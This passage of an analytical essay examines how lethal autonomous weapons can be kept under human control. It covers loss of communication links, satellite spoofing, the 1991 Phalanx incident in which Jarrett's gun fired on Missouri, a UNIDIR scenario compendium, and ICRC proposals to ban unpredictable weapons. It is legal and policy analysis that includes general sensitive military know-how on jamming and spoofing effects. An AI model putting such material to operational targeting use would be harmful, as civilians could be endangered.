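If the weapon keeps searching for anything that matches its target profile after the link fails, the only human control left is what people exercised before launch. The military loses nothing when the link fails, so jamming it doesn't help the enemy. But errors the supervisor would have caught now lead to strikes. In the earlier calculation for a six-hour search, a supervisor who stopped half the errors reduced the chance of a wrongful strike from about 70 to 45 per cent. If the link failed after three hours, the chance would be about 59 per cent.

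The responses can also follow one another. A munition might wait two minutes, then return, or deactivate if it does not have enough fuel to return. It could also keep searching after losing its link, but only over part of the area, such as a stretch of open sea. Each added rule makes the weapon's behaviour harder for its crew to foresee, so testers need to cut the link at many points in the flight and check what happens.

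### False satellite positions

All of these responses depend on the weapon's other systems, and an enemy that attacks the link may also attack satellite navigation. Jamming can leave a weapon unable to determine its position. Spoofing, or sending false signals, is worse for an area limit because it gives the weapon a wrong position that looks normal. A RUSI analysis cited by the Indian news outlet ThePrint found that Russia and Ukraine began expanding their use of both methods on a significant scale in late 2022.

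Suppose a commander has assessed a square 5 km wide, and false signals shift the munition's calculated position 3 km west of its true position. The munition's computer keeps the calculated position inside the square, so the munition actually searches a square 3 km further east, and 60 per cent of that ground lies outside the area she assessed. The perimeter software has worked correctly, and the munition's log shows no violation. An investigator would have to compare the log with the actual location of the strike to discover the error.

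A drone can also navigate by camera, comparing the ground below with a stored map or tracking how the ground moves through the picture. Sweijs and colleagues report that Ukrainian developers have built such systems for drones without a radio link or satellite positions. Weather can make these systems fail. In the American and Ukrainian test, light rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent it off course. The operators chose not to intervene, and the drone corrected itself after about 20 minutes. At 100 km/h, a drone could fly more than 30 km in that time.

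A timer is much harder to disrupt from outside, because an onboard clock can count the seconds since launch without receiving any signal. An ordinary quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by only about 0.14 seconds in two hours. Engineers must still keep the timer independent of the satellite receiver, because navigation satellites also transmit the time and false signals could shift a clock that relies on them.

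The timer can also provide a rough area limit when positions are unreliable. If a munition may fly for at most three minutes after its last reliable position, at 100 km/h it can get no more than 5 km from there in still air, or 6.5 km with a 30 km/h tailwind. The commander could leave a margin of that width around the area she has assessed. This works only if the munition detects that its position has become unreliable, for instance because the satellite receiver and camera disagree. Otherwise, only the timer for the whole flight and the fuel supply limit how far it can stray.

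### The case for attacking without a link

Autonomy is most useful to an armed force where supervision is weakest. A pilot with a clear picture and a dependable link can choose the target herself. If the link fails, a weapon that cannot select targets itself can attack only targets she has already marked.

If an army sets all its weapons to stop when they lose contact, its enemy can stop them by jamming their communications. According to CSIS, drones now carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, so effective jamming could deprive an army of most of its firepower. Stopping can also endanger civilians, because a drone that falls where it was jammed is still carrying explosives. It may be safer to let the drone finish an attack on a target that someone has checked.

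Autonomy would also protect soldiers, because a crew that supervises a drone by radio has to transmit, and Sweijs and colleagues point out that any electronic emission can give away a position near the front. By CSIS's count, a single FPV strike typically takes three to six people, and Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia. The CSIS paper argues that because Russia learns from every engagement, "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture".

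These are serious reasons to want such weapons, but they do not help a commander predict what her weapon will hit. If nobody can intervene after launch, people must exercise all their control before it, so the ICRC's requirement that the commander judge every possible strike before activation applies in full. Jamming makes that judgment more necessary because she can no longer stop the attack, and harder because she also loses the feed from the weapon's camera, which may have been her best source of information about the area.

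Much of the military need for autonomy can also be met without letting weapons search freely for targets. Onboard guidance lets a drone reach an approved target despite a nearby jammer, and a cable keeps the pilot in control within its range. Neither helps when nobody has found the target before the link fails, or when the drone flies far beyond radio range. Despite the military need in such cases, the Kyiv Independent sees no chance that Ukraine will let its deep-strike drones choose their own targets any time soon, because they spend too long over Russian cities and civilians. Bondar told the newspaper that the available software could distinguish a person from a tank, but not a soldier from a civilian.

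An expert interviewed by UNN expected operators to guide a weapon to the target area before letting it search on its own. He warned that an error during a 200 km flight without an operator could endanger friendly troops or civilians. His approach would keep the unsupervised part of the flight short and near a place someone had recently seen.

The reply does not rule out every search without a communications link. Over an uninhabited island with a single known radar, the commander can judge the possible strikes about as well without contact with the weapon as with it. The same may be true of warships in an area of sea that civilian vessels have left. Near the front in Ukraine, many civilians have fled, but some remain, so it is unsafe to assume that every vehicle is military.

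Before launching a supervised weapon, the commander can ask whether she would still launch it if she knew the link would fail a minute later. If the weapon is set to return when the link fails, she usually would. If it is set to keep searching, she needs the same limits on targets, area and time as for an unsupervised weapon. A link that works for 95 per cent of the average flight does not justify looser limits, because the enemy is likely to put its jammers near the targets, and the link will probably fail there.

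## Three weapons judged against all the conditions

A reviewer has to reach one verdict on a proposed use of a weapon, even if that use meets some conditions and fails others. Three weapons with different weaknesses show how hard this can be. A ship's close-in gun, such as the American Phalanx, shoots at missiles in the last seconds before they would hit. A loitering munition such as the Israeli Harpy searches for a radar signal and dives at its source. A hypothetical drone looks for military vehicles with an image classifier, a program that has learned from labelled pictures to tell kinds of objects apart.

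The entries in the table are assumptions about one use of each weapon, and none comes from a manufacturer.

| | Close-in gun | Radar-seeking munition | Classifier drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target profile | Anything flying towards the ship above a set speed | The signal of one type of military radar | Images the software labels as military vehicles |
| Area | Within 2 km of the ship, at sea | 20 km by 20 km, including a town | 10 km by 10 km at the edge of a town |
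| Duration | 30 minutes in automatic mode | Two hours | One hour |
| Supervision | The crew can switch it off but have only seconds | None after launch | Live video until jamming cuts it |
| On losing the link | Does not arise, because the controls are wired | Has no link, searches until it destroys itself after two hours | Keeps searching |
| Evidence about behaviour | Simple rules, many trials at sea | Simple rule, trials against known radars | 300 daylight trials without a failure |

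According to the ICRC's *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016), a stationary weapon with one task, few types of target, simple surroundings and a short operating time may be predictable enough for its operator to answer for it. The conclusion "may be very different" for a weapon that moves over a wide area, carries out several tasks and operates in cluttered surroundings. The gun is close to the first kind of weapon, and the drone is closer to the second. The munition is harder to place because it has one task and a simple target profile but a great deal of freedom in space and time.

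### A close-in gun that hit a friendly ship

During the Gulf War, on 25 February 1991, rounds from a Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett hit the battleship USS Missouri, even though the Phalanx is in theory the safest of the three weapons.

The official account is the US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, which investigators compiled to trace exposure to depleted uranium. American and British warships were shelling an Iraqi-occupied island when Iraqi forces fired an anti-ship missile from the shore. The British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down. During the engagement, Missouri released chaff, a cloud of material that confuses radar-guided missiles. Jarrett was two to three miles away with its Phalanx in automatic mode, and the gun "malfunctioned and fired a quick burst at the chaff". Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit his ship.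 Most had lost nearly all their energy and bounced off, but one pierced a thin bulkhead and went through a guest berth. There were no casualties.

The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* reports that the burst came during a second alarm, after Gloucester had left. The crew of another British ship saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up, and warned that a missile was probably coming. Missouri released chaff, which fell between the two American ships, and Jarrett's gun locked on to it. The two accounts may have merged separate events, because the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm* confirms that Missouri also used chaff against the real missile. The department's investigators were mainly interested in the ammunition, and The War Zone's version is more detailed. If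 it is right, the gun fired when no missile was in the air. The War Zone adds that Jarrett's gun had not fired at the real missile, which was out of range.

"Malfunctioned" could mean that a component failed, which would make the gun unreliable, or that the chaff matched the target profile, in which case the gun worked as designed but the profile was too broad. Either way, testers could have anticipated the situation, because ships release chaff when they expect a missile, and their crews switch the guns to automatic for the same reason. Trials over an empty sea would therefore omit the chaff that is likely to be present whenever the gun is used.

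Supervision could hardly have prevented the burst. If a gun fires 50 rounds a second and a sailor needs one second to reach the switch, the gun will have fired 50 rounds before the sailor can stop it. As with the Patriot batteries in 2003, the choice that mattered was to put the weapon in automatic mode.

The incident also shows that the area in which a gun selects targets is smaller than the area in which it can do harm. If the gun engages objects up to 2 km away and its rounds can still cause damage at 6 km, the danger area is nine times as large as the engagement area. A crew that checked only the engagement area for friendly ships would not have noticed Missouri.

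The crew could deal with this by blocking the gun from firing in the direction of a friendly ship. Seen from 4 km away, a battleship 270 metres long takes up about 4 degrees of the horizon. With a margin of 5 degrees on each side, the blocked sector would be 14 degrees, or about 4 per cent of the full circle. If the chaff was between the two ships, blocking this sector would probably have prevented the accident. But the gun could not fire at a missile approaching through the blocked sector, and the crew would have to move the sector as the ships moved.

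A reviewer could reasonably approve the gun for use at sea with a blocked sector and a short period in automatic mode. If the ship were in harbour with houses 3 km away, rounds that missed might hit the houses, even with the same gun, target profile and 30-minute limit. The reviewer would have to ask whether the crew could use another defence or limit the gun to firing out to sea. If the ship stayed at sea but the crew left the gun in automatic mode for a week, they could not keep all friendly aircraft away for that long, so they would need a dependable way to exclude those aircraft from the target profile.

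### A munition that finds the right target in the wrong place

The munition's main strength is its target profile. A military radar is a military objective by nature, so its status is unlikely to change during the flight, and cars and farm machinery do not emit a similar signal. The profile's weakness is that the signal carries no information about who is near the radar.

Suppose ten radars of the right type are in the search area, two of them in the town. If each is equally likely to switch on first, the munition has a 20 per cent chance of striking in the town. The commander cannot offset those two sites against the eight harmless ones, because on the ICRC's interpretation every strike the munition could make has to be lawful. She can exclude the town from the search area, but the two radars there would then stay in operation.

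If the radars are fixed, she can study the surroundings of the remaining eight. A mobile radar is much harder to assess. At 40 km/h, it could be 80 km from its last known position after two hours, and it could stop beside any farmhouse on the way. She would have to judge an attack at every place it might stop. Ten minutes after a sighting, it can be at most about 7 km away, so she has about 140 square kilometres to consider, or less if there are few roads. Changing the target from a fixed radar to a mobile one can therefore make an acceptable two-hour flight unacceptable, even though the munition and its error rate are the same.

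A radio link would help with this weakness. If the munition sent a picture as it approached, a supervisor might see the farmhouse and call off the dive. More trials of the radar sensor would not help, because the munition has already identified the radar correctly.

### A scenario from UNIDIR

UNIDIR has written an exercise about a similar problem. It first announced the work as *Field manual multi-domain scenario catalogue* (2026) and previewed it to diplomats in Geneva on 3 March. The work evidently became *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), published in June. The compendium contains 29 scenarios about a war between two fictional states, Alpha and Beta, and more about a war between Alpha and an armed group. According to the UN disarmament office, UNODA, UNIDIR also planned four workshops based on the scenarios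 alongside the expert group's last session.

In scenario AIR-301, Beta has hidden a mobile anti-aircraft missile system in a densely populated city. The crew move the system between narrow streets, switch on its radar only briefly and imitate the signals of civilian communications equipment. The system has already disrupted Alpha's air operations. Alpha has picked up several short emissions from the city centre, and its commanders fear that the launcher will move out of reach if they wait for better information. They are permitted to attack only the launcher and its radar, and only after positive identification.

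Persi Paoli and colleagues give no legal answer. They describe two ways to use an autonomous weapon, striking the system while it transmits or catching it as it moves between positions. They also list conditions that could change, such as the quality of the intelligence, the number of civilians nearby and the amount of electronic clutter, each in a favourable, an adverse and an uncertain version. Their questions for a reviewer include:

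- What does the commander need to know before deciding to deploy the weapon?
- Can the weapon reliably tell the missile system from civilian communications equipment?
- Has anyone tested it in a dense and cluttered city?
- What will it do if it cannot find the target, or if its users lose contact with it?
- What keeps the assessment of proportionality valid until just before the strike?
- Could Alpha achieve the same result by other means, such as a cyber operation?
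- Does the system document how it identified and classified its targets?

Persi Paoli and colleagues recommend starting with the basic conditions and adding complications step by step. For the radar-seeking munition, a reviewer could first assume that every condition is favourable: several sensors locate the launcher in the same block, its signal differs clearly from civilian ones, few people are nearby, and it stays in place long enough for a deliberate attack. If Alpha confined the munition to that block for a few minutes, and the expected harm to residents was not excessive, the attack could be lawful.

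If only the electronic clutter increases, with rooftop antennas transmitting on overlapping frequencies, the munition may dive at an apartment building. Restricting it to one block does not help if the antennas are on that block. It no longer has the narrow target profile that was its main strength in open country. If only the number of civilians increases, the munition still finds the right target, but the attack may be disproportionate.

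The radar may also transmit too briefly for the munition to reach it. If the radar is on for 30 seconds at a time and the munition flies at 50 metres per second, the munition must start within 1.5 km to arrive before the signal stops. Alpha would therefore have to keep the munition circling over the city centre, where it would have more opportunities to react to a civilian antenna. A munition could instead store the signal's last position and dive at that, but the launcher may have left by then.

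Alpha could also try to hit the launcher while it is moving. If the crew switch the radar off for the journey, a radar-seeking munition cannot find it. Alpha would then need a weapon that recognises the launcher by its appearance among vans and buses, which is the classifier drone's task.

The compendium also has a scenario that suits the gun, AIR-302, in which fast drones approach Alpha's airbase. Its questions cover the danger to people on the ground from debris and failed interceptions, and the rounds that hit Missouri raise the same issue. These exercises make it difficult to approve a weapon without saying where, and against what, an army will use it, but they supply no evidence about any weapon, so a reviewer has to bring her own test results.

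### A drone with several weaknesses at once

The drone's target profile depends on images, its search area contains civilians, and jamming is likely to cut its link, after which it keeps searching. Suppose jamming begins as soon as the drone enters the area. It flies at 60 km/h, its camera covers a strip half a kilometre wide, and there are two civilian vehicles per square kilometre. In an hour it scans 30 square kilometres and passes 60 civilian vehicles.

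In testing, the classifier labelled 300 civilian vehicles without a mistake, so its error rate in similar conditions is probably below 1 per cent. At 1 per cent, the chance of at least one wrong match among 60 vehicles is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45 per cent. The true risk may be much lower, but the tests do not establish that. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects this upper figure.

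| Change | Chance of a wrong match could be as high as |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| The link holds and a supervisor stops half the errors | 26% |
| The flight lasts ten minutes | 10% |
| Testers have run 3,000 trials without a failure | 6% |
| There is one civilian vehicle per 50 km² | 0.6% |
| The flight takes place at dusk, which nobody has tested | 100% |

If the commander accepts a risk of 5 per cent, the almost empty area is the only single improvement that makes the flight acceptable. Some combinations of the other improvements are also enough. For example, a ten-minute flight by a drone with 3,000 clean trials has a risk of at most about 1 per cent.

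The judgement also depends on what the drone does when it loses contact. If it flew home when the jamming began, it would pose little danger to anyone in the area, but it would never hit a tank there.

### Whether one strength can make up for another weakness

In this calculation, a decrease in one factor can compensate for an increase in another because the factors are multiplied. The expected number of wrong matches is the density of civilian vehicles, times the ground scanned, times the error rate, times the share of errors that a supervisor misses. For the drone this is 2 × 30 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.6. Halving any factor halves the result, so halving the drone's flight time reduces the total as much as halving its error rate.

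This works only if the reviewer knows roughly how large each factor is. At dusk she has no useful upper limit on the error rate, and must allow for the possibility that the drone mistakes every civilian vehicle for a target. Even with one vehicle per 50 square kilometres, the risk could then be as high as 45 per cent, which is the chance that the drone meets any civilian vehicle. She could make up for not knowing the error rate by choosing an emptier area, but to keep the risk below 5 per cent, it would need to have fewer than about one civilian vehicle per 600 square kilometres.

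The limit on the area must also hold when the classifier fails, so it should not depend on the same software.

A single cause can also make several protections fail together. Darkness may cause the classifier to make more errors and obscure the supervisor's view. If the error rate rises tenfold and a supervisor who had been stopping half the errors can no longer stop any, the number of wrongful strikes rises twentyfold. Jamming can cut the communications link and cause errors in the navigation system that keeps the weapon inside its area. A reviewer who counts the weapon's protections in good conditions may include several that an enemy can disable with one device.

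Some weaknesses do not appear in the calculation. The radar-seeking munition could have an error rate of zero and still kill a family beside a genuine radar. A shorter flight might help because the surroundings would have less time to change, but a better radar sensor would not. In the Jarrett incident, reducing the time in automatic mode from 30 minutes to ten might have made no difference if the chaff arrived in the first ten. A blocked firing sector addressed the actual danger. Whether one condition can replace another therefore depends on which failure the reviewer is trying to prevent.

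Where nobody can intervene, the ICRC's recommendations allow one partial substitute, a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism. But a munition that destroys itself after two hours may still strike a radar beside a bus in the first ten minutes.

In 2016, the ICRC treated human intervention as one way to reduce the risk from unpredictability. It added that even with intervention, the risk might be too high to permit the weapon's use, or might require its users to limit or give up its autonomy.

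### Case-by-case judgement or a ban on unpredictable weapons

The expert group's work draws on both approaches. Persi Paoli and colleagues recall that in 2019 the group agreed by consensus to consider a range of factors when deciding how much human involvement a weapon needs, including the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. A June 2026 draft again included operational context among the factors. But the group has also stressed that weapons inherently incompatible with IHL must be prohibited, while others require regulation. A reviewer who judged every weapon by its context alone would never reject one before asking where and how an army meant to use it.

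The ICRC wants some requirements to be met however well a weapon satisfies the other conditions. It would ban weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would also allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, and only in situations where civilians and civilian objects are absent.

Under these rules, the gun would be acceptable on the open sea, but not in a harbour surrounded by houses. The munition would meet the requirement on targets, but its users could not send it over the town or over inhabited farmland, even against a radar whose destruction would cause little civilian harm. Existing law would allow that strike if the commander had taken the necessary precautions and the expected harm was not excessive. The ICRC's proposal is stricter here because it excludes situations in which civilians would die if an assessment were mistaken.

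The ICRC's rules would bar the drone from operating at the edge of the town, whatever its error rate. It is less clear whether the ban on unpredictable weapons would prohibit its use everywhere. If its software is fixed and its users fly it only in conditions like those tested, they have some basis for predicting what it will do. But if it keeps learning after launch, its program may no longer be the one tested in the 300 trials. The ICRC intends the ban to cover weapons that keep learning. It also intends it to cover complex swarms that use machine learning, because users could describe a swarm's behaviour only in probabilities that depend on the conditions they expect.

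The two approaches differ most clearly on a learning drone over an uninhabited island where everything that could trigger it is military. A reviewer who judges each case might approve it if the drone lacked the fuel to leave the island, but the ICRC's ban would still apply. The ICRC points out that the existing rule on indiscriminate weapons concerns all the normal or expected circumstances of a weapon's use, and few armies would buy a drone solely for uninhabited islands. Once an army owned one, a commander losing a battle near a town would be tempted to use it there.

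The ICRC also argues that bans work best before a weapon spreads. It cites the 1868 agreement on certain exploding bullets and the later ban on blinding lasers, both adopted before armies used the weapons in battle. These precedents are encouraging, but they covered weapons with a recognisable function. Unpredictability is a matter of degree, and an inspector cannot see from the outside whether a drone's software is still learning, so enforcement would depend heavily on reviews that each state conducts in private.

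A ban is easiest to justify for weapons that change their own target selection after launch, because a reviewer cannot use test results to work out how strict the other limits need to be, and an army could still develop versions with fixed software. A drone with a fixed classifier may be predictable at noon and unpredictable at dusk, so reviewers must still judge case by case whether it is "sufficiently" predictable. The ICRC covers this with a separate prohibition on using a weapon when its user cannot adequately foresee its effects. A reviewer could apply that rule by approving the drone for daylight only and requiring new trials before anyone flew it in the dark.
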